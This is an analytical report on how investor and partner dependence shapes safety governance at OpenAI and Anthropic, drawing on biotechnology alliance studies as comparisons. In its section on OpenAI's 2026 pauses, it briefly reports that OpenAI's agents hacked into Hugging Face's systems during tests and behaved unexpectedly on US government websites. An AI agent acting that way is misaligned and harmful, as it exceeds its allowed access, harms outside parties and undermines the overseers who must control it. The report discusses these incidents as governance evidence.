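### The rise and fall of OpenAI's return cap

OpenAI once capped investors' returns, which reduced their appetite for risk. When it set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it limited the first investors to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. It expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

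Suppose the investor's stake has reached $1 billion and OpenAI has a new model to test. It can test the model fully and keep the stake at $1 billion, or rush the release, with equal chances of tripling the stake or wiping it out. Without a cap, rushing is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, the investor would still receive only $1 billion if the stake tripled, so rushing is worth $500 million on average and full testing is the better choice. If the stake had reached only $100 million, the cap would make no difference, because even a tripled stake would be far below it.

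Even with a fixed cap on returns, investors want their money soon, since $1 billion in five years is worth less to them than $1 billion now. Microsoft's cap appears to have been set to rise by 20% a year from 2025. An investor who wanted 20% a year and was certain to reach such a cap would lose nothing by waiting. The rising cap left less for the nonprofit, but it may have made an investor who expected to reach it more patient.

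Investors then made their funding conditional on OpenAI ending this capped-profit structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion and said it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In May, Sam Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with several strong developers. OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 restructuring, and SoftBank completed its investment in December.

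This is the best-documented case of expected returns changing a lab's mission safeguards, because the investors' condition, the deadline and the sum at stake are all known. The change also happened because OpenAI needed the money to keep up with its rivals and its leaders wanted ordinary shares that they could offer to anyone.

OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors got uncapped shares, and the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board. Removing the cap did not directly shorten any safety test, but it gave investors more to gain from taking risks if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is also when its models are likely to be most dangerous.

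### What directors may give up for the mission

Delaware law does not fix how much weight directors of a public benefit corporation should give to profit, its stated purpose or the people it affects. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold any decision that a person of sound judgement could have made. Anthropic's board could therefore almost certainly delay a model for six months, even if that cost shareholders $84 billion. It could probably also release the same model without delay, as long as it had considered the risks.

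Directors of an ordinary company can delay a product too, but they generally have to connect the delay to shareholders' long-term benefit. They have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may turn down such an offer for the sake of its mission.

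Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so almost any investment fund could qualify. Someone injured by a model might be able to sue for compensation, but could not ask a court to make the directors give safety more weight.

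The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can separately enforce the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust, but outside shareholders have a much harder time doing so. Sharma found that to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the relevant shares for a year beforehand and throughout the suit. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock presumably does not count toward that 10%.

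A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders on its mission at least every two years. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. A shareholder who believed the company had neglected safety would therefore have little evidence to present in court.

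### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also said its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company acknowledged that its existing safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them before (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to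 risk*, 2026).

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal business. By his reading, Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow down alone. It also told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. That plan would be hard to combine with a long pause that rivals did not join.

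Legal risk may explain some of the restraint in the prospectus. Shareholders can sue over broken promises in a prospectus, and Anthropic warned that even its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A cautious prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what the board would do in a crisis. It could still help the board, because investors who bought shares after reading that safety might delay a model will find it harder to complain about a delay.

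Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if they rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment, Sharma reports. A lab in a race will always be tempted by this argument, so it makes sense to require approval from trustees who have no financial stake. The rule works only if managers admit that they are relying on this argument.

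### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In a July 2025 Slack message that Wired published, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

He gave competition as the reason. The region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He also saw that the prospect of money in later rounds might give investors soft power over the company, making their requests harder to refuse. He planned to accept purely financial investment and refuse any other requests.

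Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead another in February 2026. There is no public sign that either investor asked for weaker safety rules. But Anthropic did relax its standards for whose money it would take, since it had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors in 2024.

It is hard to say whether investors or competitors caused that change. Anthropic wanted more capital because its rivals were spending so much, and the investors who could supply it expected a return. Amodei might not have had to write the memo if every lab had raised less.

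### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

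Reuters reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that some investors were privately pushing Anthropic to find a way out of the dispute and that Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The company's partners were more supportive in public. Microsoft asked the court in California to suspend the designation, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all told customers that they could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence. All three sell Claude, so they had commercial reasons to support Anthropic.

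Anthropic kept its restrictions and sued. A federal court in California largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

The demand to weaken a safeguard came from the government, and Anthropic resisted it even though its investors were nervous. Investors did not withdraw their money, and the company's valuation rose from about $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, no doubt mainly because its sales were growing so fast. Investors might be less tolerant of a long pause in releases, which would affect every customer instead of one.

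Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. It put the loss at several hundred million dollars. It presented the restriction as a matter of national security, and the restriction also hurt some of its competitors.

### Why both labs loosened their safety frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, although OpenAI promised to say publicly when it did so. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time some testers had to examine its models from months to days, which the newspaper's sources blamed on competition.

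Anthropic followed in February 2026, dropping a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop if competitors kept going.

Both changes came within about two weeks of an enormous funding round, but the timing is weak evidence of investor pressure because the labs raise money so often that almost any policy change would fall close to a round. Neither company's explanation mentions investors, and competition alone is enough to explain the changes. Investors would also have had little need to ask for them, because their interest in growth and the labs' fear of falling behind led to the same decision.

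Critics put more of the blame on the labs' leaders. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". A group of academics, technologists and campaigners, including the economist Oliver Hart, signed it around the time of the offering. The statement offers no evidence that investors asked for weaker pledges. If the statement is right about the branding, investors are paying for Anthropic's reputation. A public accident would damage that reputation badly, but a small change to a policy document might leave it intact.

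In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that AI leaders excuse themselves by claiming they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He is unsure whether that justifies building the technology, or whether being paid billions of dollars to do so changes the answer. But he is confident that anyone who uses this excuse has a duty to try to change the circumstances. Amodei has publicly called for the industry to pace itself, which is at least a step in that direction.

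### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, days after Anthropic's offering, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

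These people know the models well, so their fears deserve weight. But they were predicting what executives would do, and the report names no investor who had asked for a release. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited its earlier delay in training a model.

Stock market pressure cannot explain why staff at both companies were worried, because Anthropic had been listed for less than a week and OpenAI was still private after Altman postponed its offering. The fears could instead come from the companies' private investors, who paid high prices, or from what Altman called a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which both companies are in. He described this dynamic as "a bad thing" and wanted more caution.

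The labs had kept these models from the public, presumably losing some sales, but the sacrifice was limited because a lab can use an unreleased model to write its code and speed up its research. Investors who expect to profit from the next model may be happy for the lab to keep the current one to itself, even if the staff who work with it every day are unhappy about it.

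## What happened to small firms that depended on large partners in biotechnology and other industries?

Biotechnology companies have depended on larger partners since the 1970s, so economists have been able to study hundreds of their contracts and how the alliances ended. A typical biotechnology company has a promising discovery but little money. A large drug company pays for the research, helps develop the drug and sells it. In 1998, biotechnology companies raised $6.2 billion from such alliances, three times as much as they raised from public and private equity combined.

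Research at small biotechnology firms, like research at AI labs, is expensive and its results are uncertain. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) reports that of 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995, only 14% had led to an approved product by December 1998. Among alliances that started at the discovery stage, 5% had.

Biotechnology companies and their drug company partners often disagree about when to stop testing. In one of Lerner and Malmendier's examples, the biotechnology company's scientists want more experiments to satisfy a leading journal, while the drug company thinks it has enough evidence to apply for approval. This resembles a dispute over how long to test an AI model, though these scientists want a publication rather than a safer product. The drug company may also want to stop sooner when research is going badly, because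 founders attached to their discovery can continue a failing project for too long.

### Firms short of money give up more control

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, examined 200 contracts and counted how many of 25 control rights went to the company paying for the research. These included the rights to manufacture the product, to market it alone and to shelve the project. Biotechnology companies with more revenue and financial resources gave up fewer of these rights. The pattern held after adjusting for the year of signing and earlier dealings between the two companies.

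ALZA, a Californian company that developed new ways to deliver drugs into the body, gave up control to the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy in a deal signed in January 1978. At the time, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got eight of ALZA's eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, the right to license any ALZA product and a veto over ALZA's other alliances.

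Even so, Ciba-Geigy struggled to direct the research. Lerner and Malmendier recount that ALZA's scientists grew tired of waiting for the review panels and went directly to senior Ciba-Geigy officials for permission to work with other companies. Ciba-Geigy worried that its secrets would leak, so it shared less of its own technology. In November 1981 it agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA. Votes and vetoes give much less control when the people doing the work won't accept them. OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in 2023, when they had the power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the staff accept the decision.

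ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. In early 1991 it feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of money and then demand concessions. It sold shares to the public in May and waited until December to announce an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow, in which it kept an equal role in planning American marketing.

A small firm can also accept less money in exchange for control. Repligen and Eli Lilly negotiated at length over who would manage the clinical trials of an anti-inflammatory treatment, which meant deciding which drugs to pursue and when. Control over trials is probably the closest equivalent to an AI lab's control over its releases. Repligen kept a good deal of control over its lead drug, and it accepted a lower royalty than the two companies had first planned in order to keep the right to manufacture it.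 But Lilly could still end the project. It extended the project in June 1995 and cancelled it three months later, citing a change in priorities.

### Alliances signed when money was scarce

In *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) studied 200 alliance agreements that biotechnology companies signed from 1980 to 1995, comparing those signed when the companies could easily sell shares with those signed when they could not. When money was scarce, the larger company was more likely to get most of the control, and the alliances were significantly less successful. An earlier version of the study (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) traced the poor results to agreements that were signed in a weak market and gave the larger company most of the control. The companies were unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market later improved.

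The renegotiations are good evidence that the original terms reflected bargaining power. New research results might also prompt companies to renegotiate, but they would not explain why the changes followed the stock market. OpenAI's history with Microsoft looks similar. OpenAI granted exclusive cloud rights and a veto when it had few other sources of money, and recovered much of its freedom once SoftBank, Amazon and others were willing to finance it.

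The lower success rate is harder to interpret, because the firms that had to sign in a bad year may already have been weaker. It is also a very poor measure of safety. Success here means progress towards an approved drug, so an alliance would count as a failure if the partner dropped a drug because it harmed patients.

Small firms in other kinds of alliance have also had trouble protecting themselves. *Alliance Dynamics for Entrepreneurial Firms*, a working paper from the Spanish business school IESE, reports that small firms are no more likely than large ones to have their contracts renegotiated. But they tend to invest more in the relationship than their contracts protect, which exposes them to hold-up, where a partner demands better terms after the investment has been made.

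### What partners usually got

*Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2002) covers 126 contracts from the 1990s, in which small companies did early-stage genetic research for a larger client. The table combines its counts with Lerner and Malmendier's counts from 584 research agreements signed between 1980 and 2001.

| Term | How common it was | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
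| The partner bought shares in the small firm | 81 of 126 | Robinson and Stuart |
| The partner got a board seat with its shares | 11 of 126 | Robinson and Stuart |
| Only the partner could leave at will after a set date | 51 of 126 | Robinson and Stuart |
| Only the small firm could do so | 0 of 126 | Robinson and Stuart |
| Ownership normally returned to the small firm if the project ended | 75 of 126 | Robinson and Stuart |
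| The partner could end the agreement without a specific trigger | 39% of 584 | Lerner and Malmendier |
| The partner could do so and keep broad rights to the technology | 11% of 584 | Lerner and Malmendier |

Few partners sat on the small firm's board, and none of the 126 contracts gave a partner a majority of seats. The average shareholding was between 5% and 11% of the small firm's value, depending on the calculation, so Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are only a little larger than was normal in biotechnology. The companies ran their projects through joint committees, usually with equal numbers from each side, and either side could generally block a decision. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board was a similar idea.

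The drug company's main power over the small firm was the right to end the deal. Lerner and Malmendier argue that it needed this right because a small firm might spend the money on its other projects, and no contract could describe good research precisely enough to prevent that. The threat to leave was particularly strong when the partner also had the right to keep the technology. Partners were more likely to get both rights when the companies had not yet chosen a drug to work on, which is when research is hardest to specify. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 gives it some of the same security.

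Some contracts also restricted the large partner. Bayer bought about $96 million of shares in Millennium Pharmaceuticals in 1998 and had to promise not to increase its holding for three years. Amazon's 12% cap on its Anthropic stake is a weaker limit because Amazon can waive it.

In the published version of the study, Robinson and Stuart (2007) reported that a partner's rights often depended on the size of its stake. In a companion article, *Network effects in the governance of strategic alliances* (2007), they found that well-connected biotechnology firms received more funding and sold smaller stakes. A partner may need less formal control over a well-connected firm because bad behavior would damage the firm's reputation across the industry.

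### Roche and Genentech

Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, kept much of its independence for almost two decades under a majority owner. Roche, a Swiss drug company, agreed to buy 60% of it in 1990. Roche took only two of the 13 board seats and could not raise its stake above 75% unless it bought the whole company by June 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The companies later extended Roche's option to buy the rest, and Roche used it in 1999. Roche then sold part of Genentech back to the public in three offerings between July 1999 and March 2000, according to the Associated Press (2009).

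Roche owned all of Genentech for about a month in 1999 and could set the terms of their later relationship. According to Genentech's *Schedule 14D-9* (2009), a filing to shareholders, Roche took three of seven board seats, and its directors had to approve large acquisitions, large sales of assets and most new issues of shares. Genentech also had to negotiate with Roche for at least three months before it could license a product to anyone else.

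The rules protected Genentech's other shareholders mainly on price. Roche could merge the two companies only if holders of a majority of the other shares approved, or if it paid at least a fair value set by two investment banks. These terms did not guarantee that Genentech would stay independent. Roche could also demand at any time that its share of board seats match its shareholding, rounded up. Its 55.9% stake entitled it to four of the seven seats.

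Roche had not used this right by July 2008, when it offered $89 a share for the rest of Genentech. A committee of Genentech's independent directors wanted $112, so in February 2009 Roche went directly to shareholders with a lower offer of $86.50. Outsourcing-Pharma reported that month that Roche was "not prepared to continue the existing relationship" and had not ruled out taking a majority of the board even if its offer failed. The two sides settled in March at $95 (Fierce Biotech, 2009). The protections helped the other shareholders get about 7% more than Roche first offered, but Roche still chose when to end Genentech's independence.

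Roche promised to run Genentech's research and early development as a separate centre. Genentech's *Not business as usual* says the company also kept its name, a chief executive and a board. Genentech has continued to produce important medicines, including the cancer drug Tecentriq, which American regulators approved in 2016, and the multiple sclerosis drug Ocrevus, which they approved in 2017. This fits Roche's promise, but both drugs grew out of work from before or around the takeover, and nobody knows what an independent Genentech would have developed. Roche had a strong reason to leave the scientists alone, because it had paid tens of billions of dollars for their expertise and they were free to resign.

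### How Regeneron stayed independent

Regeneron, an American biotechnology company, took a lot of money from the French drug company Sanofi without losing its independence. Sanofi began funding Regeneron's antibody research in 2007 and eventually owned about a fifth of its shares. The contract capped Sanofi's stake at 30%, and on most questions Sanofi had to vote either as Regeneron's board recommended or in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. Regeneron's founders also held shares that carried ten votes each.

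Regeneron also earned income from Eylea, an eye drug that it sold itself in the United States and with a different partner, Bayer, in the rest of the world. In 2020 Sanofi sold nearly all its Regeneron shares for about $11.7 billion, and Regeneron bought back $5 billion of them. Sanofi and Regeneron still share the profits from Dupixent, a drug for eczema and asthma with sales of about $14 billion in 2024.

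Anthropic has similar protections. Its founders control the general vote, its partners have no votes, and it has more than one large backer. Regeneron's experience suggests that such protections can last more than a decade. But Regeneron has been very successful, which probably explains a good part of its independence. A company whose first drugs had failed might have had to accept whatever terms Sanofi offered.

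### When start-ups take money from companies that could copy them

Young technology companies can take investment from large corporations, which may want to learn from their technology, or from safer investors such as venture capital funds. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when they choose corporations, using data on 701 companies in five industries from 1979 to 2003. Start-ups took the risk when they needed money or manufacturing capacity that established companies were best able to provide. They were also more willing if they could protect themselves by keeping their technology secret or by waiting for a better time to accept the corporation's investment.

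The researchers also interviewed investors and found that corporate investors often preferred to avoid a board seat and its duties so that they could pursue their own company's interests. Amazon and Google may therefore have given up less than it appears by not having board seats at Anthropic.

Frontier labs fit the first half of this finding well, since few companies besides their partners can supply gigawatts of computing. But the labs are less able to protect themselves through secrecy. Microsoft's licence has covered some of OpenAI's research methods, and the Federal Trade Commission's staff found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Katila and colleagues studied only whether start-ups accepted the money, so their results don't show how often corporations later copied the start-ups.

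### Argo AI

Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, lost both of its main backers at about the same time. Ford promised it $1 billion in 2017. In 2019, Volkswagen agreed to a $2.6 billion deal, consisting of cash and its own self-driving unit, that valued Argo at more than $7 billion. Each carmaker planned to use Argo's technology in its vehicles.

In October 2022 Ford decided that profitable, fully self-driving cars were still a long way off and that it would rather spend the money on driver assistance. Ford and Volkswagen stopped investing in Argo, a self-driving car company. Argo, which had about 2,000 employees, could not find new investors and closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and later hired around 550 former Argo staff for a new driver-assistance unit.

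Having two partners did not save Argo, because both were carmakers facing the same costs and doubts, and it had very little income from anyone else. Both carmakers lost interest, and neither is known to have threatened Argo over how it tested its cars. A veto or a board seat does nothing to reduce the risk that a partner will lose interest. A lab with large sales could survive losing a partner this way much more easily. Anthropic could probably replace Amazon's and Google's remaining conditional funding, but a small lab without customers would be in roughly Argo's position.

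### How well the comparison fits AI labs

The largest labs are far richer than the firms in these studies. ALZA had about two weeks of cash left when it signed with Ciba-Geigy, while Anthropic could meet its existing commitments until late 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. The link between running short of cash and losing control therefore applies better to OpenAI in 2019, or to OpenAI if investors stopped covering its losses, than to Anthropic after its public offering.

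But money solved more problems for a biotechnology company than it does for an AI lab. ImmuLogic could sell shares and spend the proceeds on scientists and laboratories, whereas Anthropic may still have to wait years after selling shares for a new data centre, which only a handful of companies can supply at the scale it needs. A small drug developer could also approach dozens of large drug companies, many of which needed its discoveries. Of the 691 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1963 and 1999, 38% came from outside the company that brought them to market.

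Having several compute suppliers partly protects Anthropic from dependence on any one of them. A biotechnology company usually had one partner for each drug, so if that partner left, the drug might never reach patients. If one supplier withdrew, Anthropic would lose computing capacity but still have a product to sell.

Patents protect a biotechnology company even after it has told its partner exactly how a drug works. AI labs rely mostly on secrecy, so they can't easily recover an advantage once a partner has learned their methods. But a partner gains less from copying a frontier model, which is out of date within months, than from copying a drug, which can stay valuable for the whole life of its patent. Patents may also help poor companies less than they seem to. Lerner and Merges found that among firms with few financial resources, those with more patents gave up more control, possibly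 because partners demanded more from firms that had more to offer.

These studies counted contract rights, approvals, renegotiations and investments. They did not measure harm to patients or the quality of clinical trials. They are good evidence that a firm's finances affect who makes its decisions, but they cannot show whether giving a partner more control makes a product more dangerous. A large drug company might even run more careful trials than a small one, because it has more experience and more to lose from a lawsuit.

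Drug regulation makes this gap in the evidence especially important for AI. Ciba-Geigy could outvote everyone else on ALZA's board, but it could not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration had accepted the evidence that the drug was safe and effective. Partners and small firms could argue about which trials to run and when, but an independent regulator would still check the results. A frontier lab in the United States generally needs no such approval to release a model, so a partner that gained the same power over a lab could have a much greater effect on public safety.

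## Does dependence on partners weaken governance meant to protect safety?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace all of OpenAI's. Critics worry that neither could realistically use this power against the wishes of the firms that supply its lab's chips and money. The evidence partly supports this worry. Dependence on a partner made it very risky for OpenAI's old board to dismiss its chief executive, but it did not stop OpenAI from pausing training and delaying a model in 2026.

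### The case that dependence hollows out governance

The argument has four steps:

1. A mission body has the legal power to stop a release, or to replace the managers who insist on it.
2. Using that power could cost the lab computing capacity, money or staff.
3. Partners and investors can impose this cost within days, while the harm the body wants to prevent is uncertain and may be years away.
4. The body's members know this and avoid disputes they expect to lose, so their powers survive only on paper.

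*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the fullest case that dependence on partners can weaken governance meant to protect safety. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for listed companies' tendency to shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by, say, polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but knows that their own choice will not decide the outcome, so most sell. Directors who want to stay in charge therefore adopt the polluting strategy before any bidder appears.

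OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but the chapter argues that they should have worried more about "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own a share of the lab's future profits. Unhappy employees can resign and a cloud company can stop providing computing power, while an ordinary shareholder can sell their shares. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

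Owning shares also changes how much risk a supplier wants. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion can test a model fully and keep its value, or rush the release, with equal chances of tripling its value or going bankrupt. A supplier waiting for $10 billion in rent gets the full amount if the lab tests and $5 billion on average if it rushes, so the supplier prefers testing. If the supplier instead owns 10% of the lab, its shares are worth $10 billion if the lab tests and $15 billion on average if it rushes. A supplier with both the rent and the shares gets $20 billion on average either way.

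By this reasoning, Broadcom should be a more cautious partner for Anthropic than Amazon. Broadcom bought only about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock and expects $125.2 billion in rent. Amazon held Anthropic shares and notes worth about $289 billion at the offering price, far more than the $110.0 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The difference would shrink if Anthropic paid Broadcom part of the rent in convertible notes.

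Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew a similar lesson from OpenAI's 2023 crisis. According to Board Agenda (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. The Harvard Law Review chapter acknowledges that its evidence is weak and that it can only speculate about why OpenAI's directors gave way. It was also published before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's public offering.

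### What the mission bodies have visibly decided

Anthropic created its trust because the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust's only known decisions are appointments of Anthropic directors and new trustees. The newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

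Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. These appointments fit that description, although trustees who are not AI researchers can still choose directors who will listen to researchers. The trust must also approve certain risk assessments under Anthropic's safety rules, but it is unclear whether the trust has ever rejected one.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release itself. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune (2025)).

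In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It probably would not have chosen him if it wanted a committee that would avoid raising concerns.

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. During tests that summer, its agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reported early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. Axios'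 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

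These decisions are good evidence that a lab can slow down while it depends on partners for chips and money, but they reveal much less about the committee. Beaumont attributes the delay to researchers' concerns and does not mention the committee, which may have insisted on it privately or may have had no need to. The pauses may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual. By September it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI could perhaps use chips that were not training a model to serve existing customers.

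### What silence can mean

A mission body that never opposes management in public may be powerless, but it may also get its way in private. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, for example, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts privately, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. The lack of public disputes did not mean that the directors had no power, as Unilever discovered in 2021.

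A lack of public disputes is weak evidence about whether a safety committee is effective. Suppose an effective committee would have no public dispute in nine years out of ten, and a powerless one would never have any. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after two quiet years, still put the chance that the committee is effective at about 45%.

The lack of published demands would be much stronger evidence if the committee had to publish every safety change it demanded. If an effective committee would publish at least one demand in half of all years, two years without any would lower the chance that this committee is effective to 20%. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public.

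Some stronger claims lack public evidence. Neither lab can cite a public case in which its present mission body stopped a release against management's wishes, but nobody can yet show that either body wanted to stop one and held back for fear of a partner.

### Six episodes

The table compares the argument with the main cases on record.

| Episode | At stake | What partners or others wanted | What the mission body did | Outcome | Source |
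| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Safety review before release | Microsoft wanted to test its new search engine | No known action; Altman apparently had not told the directors | The test went ahead without approval | NZ Herald |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Control of OpenAI | Investors wanted Altman back; Microsoft offered jobs to staff | Dismissed Altman, then gave way | Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left | Fried and Reiter |
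| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Profit caps, AGI clause and nonprofit control | Investors wanted uncapped shares; Microsoft wanted lasting rights | Accepted a compromise | The caps ended, but the nonprofit kept control | OpenAI |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Limits on military use | Some investors wanted a settlement | No known action | Anthropic kept its limits | Reuters |
| Fable data retention, 2026 | Monitoring for misuse | Large customers wanted more privacy | No known action | Anthropic replaced the requirement | Willing |
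| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Training and release of Astra models | Not known | Not known | OpenAI paused training twice and delayed a release | OpenAI; KQED; Beaumont |

Only Altman's dismissal fits most of the argument. The directors had the power to dismiss him and used it, but they backed down within days because nearly all the staff were likely to leave. Their motives are disputed, which weakens the case. Fried and Reiter think they acted partly for safety reasons, but OpenAI's later investigation found that the cause was a breakdown in trust. The case also doesn't support the claim that mission bodies avoid conflict, because these directors started one. Their successors may have learned to be more careful, but that is a guess about private motives.

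Investors clearly got a safeguard removed in the restructuring. But the nonprofit kept control of the company, largely because of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not need Microsoft's computing power or SoftBank's money. A body meant to protect a lab's mission may therefore be much stronger when a public official backs it.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's managers defended the safeguard themselves, so the trust had no reason to step in. A body set up to protect a lab's mission matters most when managers want to take a risk it opposes, and the public record contains almost no such cases.

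### Do votes and several suppliers protect a lab?

Anthropic's partners hold stock without a general vote, and its founders control that vote, so no bidder can take over the company against the founders' wishes. This addresses Hart and Zingales's concern well, but it does little to address the Harvard Law Review chapter's concern about people who can withhold labour or chips whether or not they vote. Anthropic has even formalised its employees' power by letting them and the founders together override the trust.

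Having several suppliers protects a lab better than relying on one, unless they all make the same demand. Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing in 2023, so by withdrawing it Microsoft could have done more damage than any single company could do to Anthropic in 2026.

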